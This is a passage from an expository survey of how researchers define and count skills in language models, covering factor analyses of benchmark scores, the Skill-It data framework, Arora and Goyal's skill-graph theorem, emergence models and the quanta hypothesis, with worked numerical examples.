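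Other teams found more factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance, so none dominated. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used two language models to propose names for the factors based on the tests with the highest loadings, including "long-document comprehension", "social & ethical judgment" and "precision & fidelity", which covers exact agreement with a reference answer. Kearns found five factors in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and questions.

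| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Holm and colleagues, Danish tests | 83 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures based on human abilities | 2 |
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First three principal components | 3 |
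| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85 per cent threshold | 8 |

### Why the counts differ

The choice of tests can change the number of factors even when the models stay the same. Suppose there are two arithmetic tests and two reading tests, with the loadings given above. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.68 and tests of different kinds at 0.32. The two largest factors explain 2.32 and 1.04 units of variance, so Kaiser's rule keeps both. If the analyst drops one of the reading tests, the figures fall to 1.91 and 0.77, and the rule keeps only one.

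In real data too, the factors found depend on which tests are included. When Holm and colleagues analysed ScandEval, a benchmark for Scandinavian languages, Kaiser's rule gave one factor for its eight Danish tests and two for all 24 tests. In the study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues, three of the four tasks that defined the language-modelling factor measured how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and the fourth was similar. Without such tasks, this factor would probably not have appeared. The single factor found by Haznitrama and colleagues may partly reflect the kinds of test that developers like to report. Haznitrama and colleagues also built their own tests, including a visual puzzle based on Raven's matrices, in which one has to complete a grid of patterns. Scores on it were almost unrelated to average scores on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09), though this figure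 is uncertain because there were so few models.

The choice of models also affects the factors. In the 2023 study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues, two models from OpenAI's InstructGPT series had reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11, while the next best had 1.04 and most were below zero. Any test on which those two did unusually well would tend to load on the reasoning factor. That may be why tests of social bias, truthfulness and recognising toxic comments load on it about as strongly as school mathematics does. Burnell, Hao and colleagues suggest that the bias and truthfulness tests require a model to reason in the moment rather than rely on stored associations. Both explanations fit the loadings. Public leaderboards have a different problem, because many of their entries are slight variations on the same model. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591 for this reason. They got very similar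 results with looser cuts that left 1,599 and 2,415, so near-duplicates probably did not create their general factor.

The effect of the stopping rule depends on sample size. In a very large random table, chance correlations are tiny, so parallel analysis will keep even weak factors. Holm and colleagues applied both rules to 2,859 models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The first factor explained 97 per cent of the shared variance, but parallel analysis kept a second factor where Kaiser's rule kept one. Small samples make the loadings unreliable. With 29 models, the three-factor solution had a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, well outside the usual standards. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had expected this and ran a second, Bayesian analysis that works better with few models, which also gave three factors.

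Good fit does not show that a factor is a skill either. Ilić and Gignac's model had an acceptable fit, with a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089, but Kearns argues that its general factor mostly reflects model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the BIG-Bench Hard data gave a dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns then let model size influence the factors directly and put the scores on a logistic scale, on which an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than one from 50 to 51. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main factors with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance.

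Kearns's results only partly support the conclusion that the general factor was an illusion caused by size. When Kearns changed the scale and left size out, the three factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as before, so most of the result seems to come from the change of scale. Size also explained only about 47 per cent of the variation in the dominant factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Models that do better on one task than their size predicts tend to do better on others too, perhaps because of better training data or methods.

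The change of scale also matters because factors may partly sort tests by difficulty. Kearns's first three factors start to rise at successively larger model sizes. The first covers tasks such as counting objects, and the third covers tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Maimon and colleagues found that a test of spotting paraphrases in news and a test on legal contracts share a factor, and suggested that this is because both are relatively easy. In such cases, two tests may share a factor because the same models fail both, even if for different reasons.

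### The same fit, different skills

Even if the analysts agree on the tests, the models, the scale and the number of factors, the factors are not unique, because rotating them does not change the fit. In the earlier example, each arithmetic or reading test corresponds to a point whose two coordinates are its loadings. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each test new loadings, which are the sum and the difference of its old loadings, each divided by √2.

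| Test | Loadings before rotation | Loadings after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.71 and 0.42 |
| Reading | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.71 and −0.42 |

The new loadings imply a correlation of 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, as before. The factors still explain 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 of the variance in each test. Each model's predicted scores also stay the same. For example, a model with a level of 1 on the first old factor and 0 on the second has a predicted arithmetic score of 0.8. After the rotation, its levels are 0.71 and 0.71, and its predicted score is still 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.42 × 0.71 = 0.8.

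The two solutions fit any set of scores equally well, but they describe the models differently. The rotation replaces an arithmetic skill and a reading skill with one general ability that helps equally with both tests, and a contrast that measures how much better a model is at arithmetic than at reading. The general ability accounts for 74 per cent of the variance that the factors explain, whereas the arithmetic and reading skills each accounted for 50 per cent. Few people would call the contrast a skill, since a higher value means doing worse at reading.

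Analysts choose between such solutions by convention. The varimax method rotates the factors so that each test has a few large loadings and the rest are near zero, which tends to produce separate skills. PCA tends to produce a general ability, because its first component explains as much of the variation in scores as possible. Its components must be at right angles to one another, so if the first gives every test a positive weight, each later one must give some tests a negative weight. When Kearns applied PCA to the BIG-Bench Hard scores, only the first of five components had positive weights on every task. Ruan and colleagues' "reasoning" component may therefore be closer to "reasoning relative to other abilities".

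Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that the data fix the loadings only up to a rotation, and they do not claim that eight is the uniquely correct number of skills. A confirmatory analysis can prevent rotation by setting certain loadings to zero in advance, but then the factors depend on the analyst's theory, and the method loses much of its advantage over the expert taxonomies. Burnell, Hao and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and report that a rotation with uncorrelated factors gave very similar results. This makes it less likely that their three factors depend on one choice of rotation, though both rotations favour simple patterns of loadings.

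### Varying together across models

Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can miss skills that models share. If every model in the table adds three-digit numbers perfectly, the addition column has no variance and the analysis cannot use it. Addition might still be a distinct skill inside those models, with separate groups of neurons for each digit of the answer, as in Llama 3 8B.

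The method can also group abilities into one factor when they are unrelated inside a model. If developers who add more mathematics to the training data usually add more code too, scores on mathematics and programming will rise together, even if the two abilities rely on different parts of the network.

A general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Suppose models have ten skills that vary independently, and each of a large set of tests draws equally on a random five of them. Any two tests share 2.5 skills on average, so the average correlation between tests is 0.5, and a single factor explains about half of the variance. If each test draws on eight of the ten skills, the average correlation is 0.8. Researchers have found similar average correlations for language models, with 0.56 among the 27 tasks of the 2023 study and 0.73 among Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests.

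Psychometricians, who measure mental abilities, can reasonably reply that a factor was never supposed to be a part of the mind. Some of them explain the general factor in people in much the same way, by noting that complex tasks need several abilities at once, and Burnell, Hao and colleagues give this as the likely reason human abilities correlate. They also point out that tests based on such factors predict results at school and work, and help to identify learning disabilities. Maimon and colleagues similarly call the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", and use the word "skill" only as a description.

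Factors predict language models' performance well. Ruan and colleagues used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict accurately how GPT-4 would perform as an agent. Kearns hid one of 19 tasks at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from the scores of weaker models. The average squared error was 1.16 with factors, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone, though the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. So factors contain information about models, but rotating them leaves these predictions unchanged, so the predictions cannot show which set of factors is the right one. They support using factors to summarize performance, but not the claim that counting factors counts the skills in a model.

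Factors still provide some evidence that abilities can vary separately. Burnell, Hao and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' instructions, tended to have higher reasoning scores and lower language-modelling scores. The clearest case is a pair of small OpenAI models of the same listed size. GPT-3 ada scored −0.51 on language modelling and its instruction-tuned counterpart scored −4.00, but their comprehension and reasoning scores were nearly the same. This suggests that a model can lose much of its ability to predict ordinary text without losing comprehension or reasoning, although both models had little of either to lose.

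Factors look much less like discrete skills when judged by all-or-none acquisition. A model's level of a factor is a number on a continuous scale, with no point at which the model goes from lacking the skill to having it. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They also found that some abilities that seem to emerge suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the components, and that results from small models can predict these abilities.

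## Skills as what data demand of a model

Factor analysis misses any skill that all models share. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for skills in texts instead. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill by what a model gains from training on a particular set of texts. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) links each skill to the texts that a reader can't understand without it.

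### A set of texts that a model can learn from

Chen and colleagues wanted to choose training data so that a model would learn a range of abilities from as little text as possible. They define a skill s as a unit of behaviour with an associated set of texts, X_s, such that training a model on some of those texts lowers its average loss on the rest.

This condition excludes some sets. A list of random telephone numbers would hardly qualify, because a model trained on half of the list would learn almost nothing about the other half except the format. But the condition allows skills of almost any breadth. Chen and colleagues' examples include writing questions in Spanish about some Wikipedia articles and predicting the text of tax court rulings. Three-digit sums would form a skill, but so would only those with a carry, or only those whose first number is even. We can therefore use the definition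 to judge whether a model can learn from a set of texts, but not to count the model's skills.

Chen and colleagues add some structure by asking which skills help a model learn others. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data to reach a chosen loss on B when it trains on an equal mixture of A and B than when it trains on B alone. They call a collection an ordered skill set if it has some, but not all, of the possible arrows. If every skill helps with every other, as happens when texts are grouped at random, the division into skills probably means little. If no skill helps with any other, the skills may be too narrow.

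Many natural ways of dividing data come close to one of these extremes:

| Dataset | What counted as a skill | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, instructions with answers written by a language model | The kind of instruction, such as "list" or "edit" | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks | The task category, such as question answering | 42.7% |
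| Pile of Law, legal and administrative texts | The source of the text | 3.9% |

These figures depend on how one measures an arrow. The direct method is to train one copy of a model on B and another on A and B together for the same number of steps, then compare their losses on B. This takes a training run for every pair, so for the three datasets in the table Chen and colleagues used a shortcut. They trained a model briefly on A alone and drew an arrow if its loss on B fell at all. This lenient rule may explain much of Alpaca's score, since training on any kind of instruction probably teaches the general form of an answer.

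The direct method is also ambiguous because there are two ways to count the data. In one toy reasoning task, a small model reached the target loss on the fourth skill after 2,100 steps of training on that skill alone, and after 2,700 steps on an equal mixture of the second and fourth skills. The second skill did not help if we count all the data, but it helped a good deal if we count only the data from the fourth skill, which made up about 1,350 steps' worth of the mixture. Chen and colleagues' formal definition counts all the data, while their description of how they built the graph for this kind of task counts only the data from the skill being learned.

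The arrows do not follow the logic of a task either. Chen and colleagues divided three-digit addition into three skills, one each for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. Training on a mixture of units and tens problems brought the loss on units problems down to the target in 32 per cent fewer steps than training on units problems alone, although the units digit can be worked out without the tens digits. Conversely, training on a skill that a task requires may hardly help. In a version of the reasoning task called LEGO, a model reads statements such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y" and works out the value of one letter. Each skill is finding the value of the letter at a certain position in the chain. Training on the second skill helped with the fourth, but training on the third hardly did, although the third value is needed to find the fourth.

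Tutoring researchers have used the same kind of evidence to count skills differently. Lindsey, Khajah and Mozer's method assigns two exercises to one skill if practising one helps with the other. Chen and colleagues would treat them as two skills joined by an arrow. Both choices are reasonable, so evidence of transfer between tasks cannot determine how many skills there are unless we decide how much transfer makes two skills into one.

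### Spanish, question writing, and Spanish question writing

Chen and colleagues' main example shows the difficulty. About 5 per cent of Natural Instructions is in Spanish, 4 per cent is question writing, and 0.2 per cent is question writing in Spanish. A model could presumably learn from part of any of these sets and improve on the rest, so by the definition they are three skills. Most people would probably say there are two skills, Spanish and question writing, and that the third set uses both.

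Chen and colleagues used yet another division in their experiment on this example, training a model on equal parts of four skills: writing questions in Spanish, writing questions in English, answering questions in Spanish and answering questions in English. Its loss on Spanish question writing was 4.1 per cent lower than that of a model trained only on that skill for the same number of steps, although it had seen a quarter as much Spanish question-writing data. This is good evidence that Spanish question writing draws on abilities that other tasks also teach, as the two-skill view predicts.

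This result doesn't rule out a third skill, because the mixture still contained some Spanish question writing. A better test would compare a model trained only on the other three sets with one also trained on Spanish question writing. If the first wrote Spanish questions as well as the second, there would be no reason to count a third skill. If a gap remained that only training on Spanish question writing could close, there would be something extra to learn.

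Requiring some arrows to be present and others absent does not determine the number of skills either. Suppose ten skills meet this requirement, and we randomly split the texts of one skill into two halves. Training on either half helps the model learn the other, and the remaining arrows and gaps stay much the same, so we now have an ordered skill set of eleven skills. The requirement rules out a bad division of a whole dataset, but it allows one skill in a good division to be split needlessly.

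Chen and colleagues judge the framework mainly by whether it makes training cheaper. Their algorithm, Skill-It, works in rounds. In each round it raises the share of training data from skill i by a factor that depends on how badly the model is doing at the skills that i helps:

new share of i ∝ old share of i × exp(η × Σ_j A_ij L_j)

Here A_ij is the strength of the arrow from i to j, L_j is the current loss on skill j, and η sets how fast the shares change. When Chen and colleagues trained models this way to detect the stance of a text, the loss was 13.6 per cent lower than after training on stance detection alone.

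On real data, however, the arrows may add little to a simple list of categories. For 23 task categories from Natural Instructions, Chen and colleagues report an average loss of 2.173 with random sampling, 2.115 with an equal share for each category, and 2.103 with Skill-It. Equal shares account for more than four-fifths of the improvement, and the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs. In another experiment, Skill-It chose a mixture of training data that gave a three-billion-parameter model higher accuracy after a billion tokens than uniform sampling did after three billion. The "skills" in that mixture were seven data sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, so the framework can be useful for choosing data even when its units are not skills in the ordinary sense.

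Chen and colleagues also tried to recover skills without labels. They took 500 LEGO examples, 100 for each of five skills, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into five groups. Groups based on ready-made embeddings matched the true skills 24 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. Embeddings from a model trained on the task reached 38.4 per cent. The best method recorded the loss on each example at 120 checkpoints in each of ten training runs and grouped examples with similar histories. It reached 61 per cent, far better than guessing, though the algorithm was given the number of skills. The "true" skills are also human definitions, based on position in the chain. Since the third skill hardly helps with the fourth, the model may not divide the task that way, and some of the mismatches may not be errors.

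### The skill graph

Arora and Goyal instead wanted to use scaling laws alone, without analysing training, to explain why models gain new abilities as they grow. Their skill graph links each text, which is between a paragraph and a few pages long, to the skills needed to understand it. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) lists understanding the word "because", dividing two numbers and detecting irony as possible skills.

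Arora and Goyal illustrate the idea with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" are, interpret "because", and know something about councils, permits and demonstrations. Other sentences with ambiguous pronouns require different knowledge. Arora and Goyal therefore treat the skills in a text as random. In their framework, an unspecified process draws k skills independently from a fixed distribution and writes a text that requires them. Another process adds multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", and the language model understands the text if it answers them correctly.

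The questions connect skills to loss. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable, because several words could reasonably come next. Arora and Goyal call the rest excess loss, and their argument relies heavily on the assumption that loss on the questions closely tracks it. They prove that at any point in a text, excess loss limits the error rate on at least one question, but the proof uses an artificial question about which of two lists contains the next word. They also concede that multiple-choice questions suit some skills badly. A question about irony, for example, tends to explain the joke in one of its answers.

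A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on texts that need the skill. If the model fails a text, the failure counts against every skill the text uses, even if only one of them caused it. A failed text with five skills counts against all five skills and all ten pairs of them. Under this rule, the theory doesn't require identifying which skill caused a failure, so it doesn't require defining what a skill is or what it means to combine skills.

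Under this rule, measured competence on a skill also depends on the model's other skills. Suppose a model has fully mastered 90 per cent of all skills and lacks the rest, and that each text needs eight skills. The model understands 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, of texts. Its measured competence on a skill it has mastered is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, because about half of the texts that need that skill also need at least one that the model lacks. Arora and Goyal describe their measure as a lower bound on true competence, and here it is far below the true value. The theory also defines competence as a matter of degree, so it cannot show whether a model learns a skill all at once.

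### The main theorem

Suppose each text uses k skills and a model fails a share θ of texts. If all skills are equally common, the average error rate over skills is also θ, whatever k is, because each failed text counts against k skills and each passed text counts in favour of k. But the errors could be spread unevenly. If the model fails 10 per cent of texts, the average would be the same if a fifth of the skills had an error rate of 50 per cent and the others had none. Arora and Goyal's theorem shows that the random links between skills and texts rule out such extreme concentration, provided that texts use enough skills.

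The theorem says that for any set of texts that makes up a share θ of the total, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have at most a share βθ of their texts in that set, provided that

H(θ) + kθ [H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0

where β is greater than 1 and αβ is less than 1. H(x) is the binary entropy, −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), and the logarithms here are to base 2. The result holds with near certainty if there are far more texts than skills.

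In the inequality, H(θ) reflects how many different sets of failed texts are possible. The expression in square brackets is negative and reflects how unlikely it is that a given group containing a share α of the skills would by chance receive a share αβ of all the marks against skills. If this improbability outweighs the number of possible sets, then almost certainly no set of failures is that concentrated. The theorem has to cover every possible set because nobody knows which texts a model will fail. The model trained on text from the same source, so its failures may depend on the graph in unknown ways.

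Let θ be 10 per cent, α be 20 per cent and k be 8, and suppose we want to show that 80 per cent of skills have an error rate of at most 31 per cent. Then β is 3.1 and αβ is 0.62. H(θ) is 0.469, the bracket comes to −0.604, and multiplying the bracket by kθ = 0.8 gives −0.483. The sum is −0.014, so the inequality holds. If we try for 30 per cent instead, the sum is +0.028 and the inequality fails, so the best guarantee is a little under 31 per cent. The same calculation for other values of k gives:

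| Skills per text (k) | Ceiling on the error rate for 80% of skills | Largest share of all marks that the worst fifth of skills can take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, from the average alone | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 79% |
| 8 | 31% | 61% |
| 16 | 24% | 49% |

When k = 2, the inequality has no solution, so the theorem gives no information beyond the average error rate, which is 10 per cent. As k grows, the upper bound falls towards that average.

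These are upper bounds, and they can be very loose. If skills were all-or-none and a model failed a text exactly when it lacked at least one of the skills needed, a model that failed 10 per cent of texts that each require eight skills would lack only about 1.3 per cent of skills, since 0.987⁸ is about 0.90.

### What a finer inventory changes

Every row of the table describes a model that fails the same share of texts, and only k changes. There are two reasons k can be larger. First, the texts may be more demanding. Arora and Goyal expect a college text to use more skills than a primary school text, and they predict that, at the same loss, training on more complex text will teach skills more effectively. They knew of no study that tested this. Second, the inventory of skills may be finer, since a text that uses four broad skills may use eight or sixteen narrow ones. A finer inventory therefore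 gives a stronger guarantee about the same model with the same loss.

This would be absurd if taken too far. Suppose we split every skill into two halves that always occur together. Understanding "because", for example, might become recognising that a cause follows and identifying what it caused. A text that used four skills now uses eight, and the ceiling seems to fall from 40 to 31 per cent. But each half has the same error rate as the original skill, because the same texts need it. The ceiling for the original skills would therefore have fallen too, although we have learned nothing about the model. By splitting repeatedly, we could bring it as close to 10 per cent as we liked.

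The theorem does not allow this because it assumes that each text draws its k skills independently. After the split, a text still makes only four independent draws, each of which brings in two skills, so the correct k for the calculation is still 4.

We could also divide "because" into its use in everyday stories and its use in legal documents, so that hardly any text needs both. Arora and Goyal make a similar split in their proof when some skills are more common than others. They replace each common skill with several copies, and each text uses one of them. This leaves k unchanged, and the guarantee stays the same because the number of skills does not appear in the inequality. A finer inventory can give a stronger guarantee only if its narrow skills occur in many different combinations.

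The independence assumption therefore implies a test of discreteness, though Arora and Goyal do not state it. Two skills are distinct if texts that require one are no more likely than other texts to require the other. Spanish and question writing pass this test in Natural Instructions, at least to the precision of the published figures. If they were independent, Spanish question writing would make up 5 per cent of 4 per cent of the data, or 0.2 per cent, which is the share Chen and colleagues report. Many skills in ordinary text would surely fail the test. For example, a text that requires the reader to know what a goalkeeper does is much more likely than most to require an understanding of penalties. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science, news and code, but they still assume independence within each cluster. The test also applies only to texts, so two abilities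 that pass it might still rely on the same neurons in a model, as addition and subtraction largely do in the small models that Quirke and colleagues studied.

To apply any such test, someone must say which texts need which skills. Arora and Goyal avoid this by assuming only that the graph exists, and they suppose that large models have discovered many skills that nobody has named. In practice, researchers rely on skills that already have names. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a method that improves a model's performance on one skill by adding a new token to its vocabulary and training only that token. The training texts must all require the target skill, whatever other skills they also require. A skill is identified the same way in the skill graph, by the texts that require it. To find such texts, the paper suggests using labels that experts have already written, such as those in banks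 of educational problems.

### Pairs and larger groups of skills

The theorem also covers combinations of skills. A model's competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that need both, and similarly for larger groups. Arora and Goyal show that if the loss halves, the earlier guarantee for single skills holds for pairs. If the loss falls to a quarter, that guarantee holds for groups of four.

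To see why, suppose a model fails 10 per cent of texts that use eight skills each, so 80 per cent of skills have an error rate of at most 31 per cent. Now suppose a larger model fails only 5 per cent. If we join the texts at random into pairs and count a double text as failed when either half is, at most 10 per cent of the double texts fail. Each uses 16 skills, which we can treat as eight random pairs. The inequality therefore has the same inputs as before, θ = 10 per cent and k = 8, but it now applies to pairs of skills, so 80 per cent of pairs have an error rate of at most 31 per cent.

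Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, increasing both a model's weights and its training data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. Each tenfold increase would then double the size of the groups of skills that a model can combine. The number of possible groups soon exceeds the size of any training corpus, so Arora and Goyal conclude that a model must be able to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

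The proof gives weaker evidence that models combine skills than this suggests, because it doesn't specify how to sort the 16 skills of a double text into pairs. If both skills in each pair come from the same original text, the guarantee covers texts that need both. If they come from different texts, it covers two unrelated texts placed side by side, and a model could pass by understanding each separately. Only the first way of pairing supports the conclusion about combining skills. Even then, the guarantee covers only texts of the kind the model trained on, and leaves out up to a fifth of the pairs in this example.

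Quanta Magazine quotes Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who was not involved in the work, as saying that the theory's assumptions "are not crazy by any means". The assumptions do seem plausible, but those about random skills and about the questions concern a graph that nobody has observed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the theory leaves open what the building blocks of complex behaviour are and how they combine in practice.

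### Sudden emergence and plateaus

Emergence is gradual in Arora and Goyal's theory. As the loss falls, the upper bounds on error fall smoothly and the model becomes competent at larger groups of skills. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, start from a similar graph but obtain sudden jumps by separating skills from concepts, the small pieces of knowledge that a model learns directly from texts. They liken a concept to a quantum and assume that the number of concepts a model can learn is proportional to its number of weights.

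*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) models a learner that can acquire a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill in the text. Suppose one text contains only skill a, another contains a and b, and a third contains c and d. The learner gets a from the first text and then b from the second. It never learns c or d, because they appear only together.

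In Nayak and Varshney's model, skills come in levels, and each concept belongs to one skill at each level. A language model acquires a skill when it has learned at least one of the skill's concepts and has all of the skill's prerequisites from the level below. This threshold is a modeling choice. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses the same layers of texts, concepts and skills, but requires a minimum number of concepts for each skill.

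Two skills at the same level are linked if the model has acquired the prerequisites of both and enough pairs of their concepts appear together in training texts. Nayak and Varshney assume that links are transitive. If a model has seen irony combined with cooking and cooking combined with chemistry, it can combine irony with chemistry. Under this assumption, a model can do a task that needs several skills if a path of links connects every two of them.

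With this assumption, a well-known result about random networks produces the jump. If skills have fewer than one link each on average, the network consists of many small fragments. Above one link, a single large connected group appears and grows quickly. If c is the average number of links and γ is the share of skills in the large group, then γ = 1 − exp(−cγ). A task that needs m skills succeeds at least a share γ^m of the time:

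| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large group | Minimum accuracy on a task that needs four skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

The jump depends almost entirely on the assumption that links carry over. With 1,000 skills and two links each, only about 0.2 per cent of pairs have a direct link, but about 63 per cent lie inside the large group. If a model could combine only the skills it had seen together, the share of pairs it could combine would rise in proportion to the number of links, without a jump. Nayak and Varshney offer no evidence that models can combine skills across long chains of links. The jump also does not depend on the pieces being skills. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar account of emergence in which the pieces are concepts or grammatical regularities.

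Real tasks may need skills from several levels, and a model reaches the threshold for each level at a different size. If the levels cluster around one value, accuracy rises in a smooth curve. If they form separate clusters, accuracy rises, levels off and rises again. Nayak and Varshney give an example with 100 levels, in which two-fifths of the task depends on skills around level 20, two-fifths on skills around level 60 and one-fifth on skills around level 95. Accuracy climbs in steps as the model grows, and Nayak and Varshney suggest that a plateau may be a sign of another jump.

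This explanation of plateaus is possible but would be hard to refute, because one can reproduce almost any stepped curve by choosing how much of a task depends on each level, and nobody has worked out the levels of the skills in a real benchmark. A plateau could also mean that a task needs something the training data never teach, in which case a larger model trained on similar data would not improve. Nayak and Varshney do derive one empirical result, the rule known from earlier experiments with the Chinchilla models that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as computing power increases. But the derivation uses only the part of their model in which concepts come from texts, so it does not support the levels of skills or the links between them.

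## The quanta hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues start the quanta hypothesis from the assumption that a model learns each skill either fully or not at all. They named the quantum after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts, and define it as an "indivisible computational module" that retrieves a fact, runs an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. Arora and Goyal instead treat competence on a skill as a matter of degree, and Nayak and Varshney get sudden jumps by choosing a threshold for acquiring a skill.

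If the quanta hypothesis is right, the number of skills in a model depends on how the model works inside as well as what it can do, not on who draws up the list. A model with a general method for adding three-digit numbers might need one quantum for it, or a few. A model that had memorised every sum would need 810,000, because each stored fact is also a quantum.

### From three claims to a power law

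The hypothesis consists of three claims:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a list of separate pieces of knowledge and skill. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model, or one with more training data, learns further quanta in the same order.
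3. Some quanta come into use far more often than others, and these frequencies follow a power law.

Michaud and colleagues show that these claims, with some simplifications, lead to a scaling law. Suppose that every token depends on exactly one quantum, and rank the quanta r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least frequently used. The share of tokens that depend on quantum r is

p_r = r^(−(α+1)) / Z

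where α is a positive number and Z is chosen so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that a model's average loss on the tokens that depend on a quantum is b before it learns that quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. A model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the tokens that depend on them, and b on all the others:

L_n = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

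Because the shares add up to 1, this is the same as

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

So the loss has a floor, a, and a reducible part that is proportional to the share of tokens whose quantum the model lacks. To find that share, we need the sum of r^(−(α+1)) over all ranks beyond n. An integral approximates this sum as n^(−α)/α, which gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) × n^(−α) / (αZ)

Finally, if every quantum takes up the same number of weights, C, then a model with N weights has room for N/C quanta, and its reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α). The exponent of this scaling law, α, also describes how often each quantum is needed to predict text.

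The same reasoning works for data. Suppose a model learns a quantum only after seeing τ examples that use it. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p_r examples of quantum r, so the last quantum the model learns, n, satisfies D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for data is therefore always smaller than the exponent for weights.

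The size of α makes an enormous difference to the number of quanta that a model needs:

| Quanta learned | Reducible loss left if α = 1 | Reducible loss left if α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 30% |

If α is 1, a single quantum accounts for 61 per cent of tokens, and a model has little left to learn after the first hundred quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, the most common quantum accounts for 8 per cent of tokens, and it takes about 2,400 quanta to halve the reducible loss. Halving it again takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta, or roughly ten million in total. The millionth quantum would matter for one token in 40 million. If a model needed a thousand examples of a quantum to learn it, it would need 40 billion tokens of training data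 to learn this one.

These figures are very sensitive to how one fits the scaling law. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law to the mean loss, which assumes that the floor is zero. The Chinchilla law estimates the floor separately. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the Chinchilla law an exponent for model size of about 0.34, and at that value halving the reducible loss takes only about eight times as many quanta. Some other simplifications matter less. For example, Michaud and colleagues also tried assuming that a model without a quantum guesses from token frequencies, which makes b higher for rarer quanta. The result was a power law with a small logarithmic correction.

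We can't work out how many quanta a model has from the exponent, even if we measure it perfectly, because we don't know C. Suppose we split every quantum into two halves, each taking up C/2 weights and providing half of the reduction in loss. Every model now has twice as many quanta, but the exponent stays the same, so a scaling law is compatible with quanta of any size. The hypothesis excludes such splits by calling quanta "indivisible", but we can only tell whether a quantum is indivisible by checking whether a model ever learns half of it.

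### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 sparse parity tasks, which contain quanta by design. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, exactly one of which is a 1, and its position determines which task to perform. For each task, the model must determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even at that task's own three hidden positions among the remaining 100 bits. Task frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4, so the most common task came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

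The mean loss fell roughly as a power law when Michaud and colleagues increased the number of weights, the number of training steps or the amount of data, even though the loss on each subtask dropped suddenly. The loss generally dropped first on the common subtasks.

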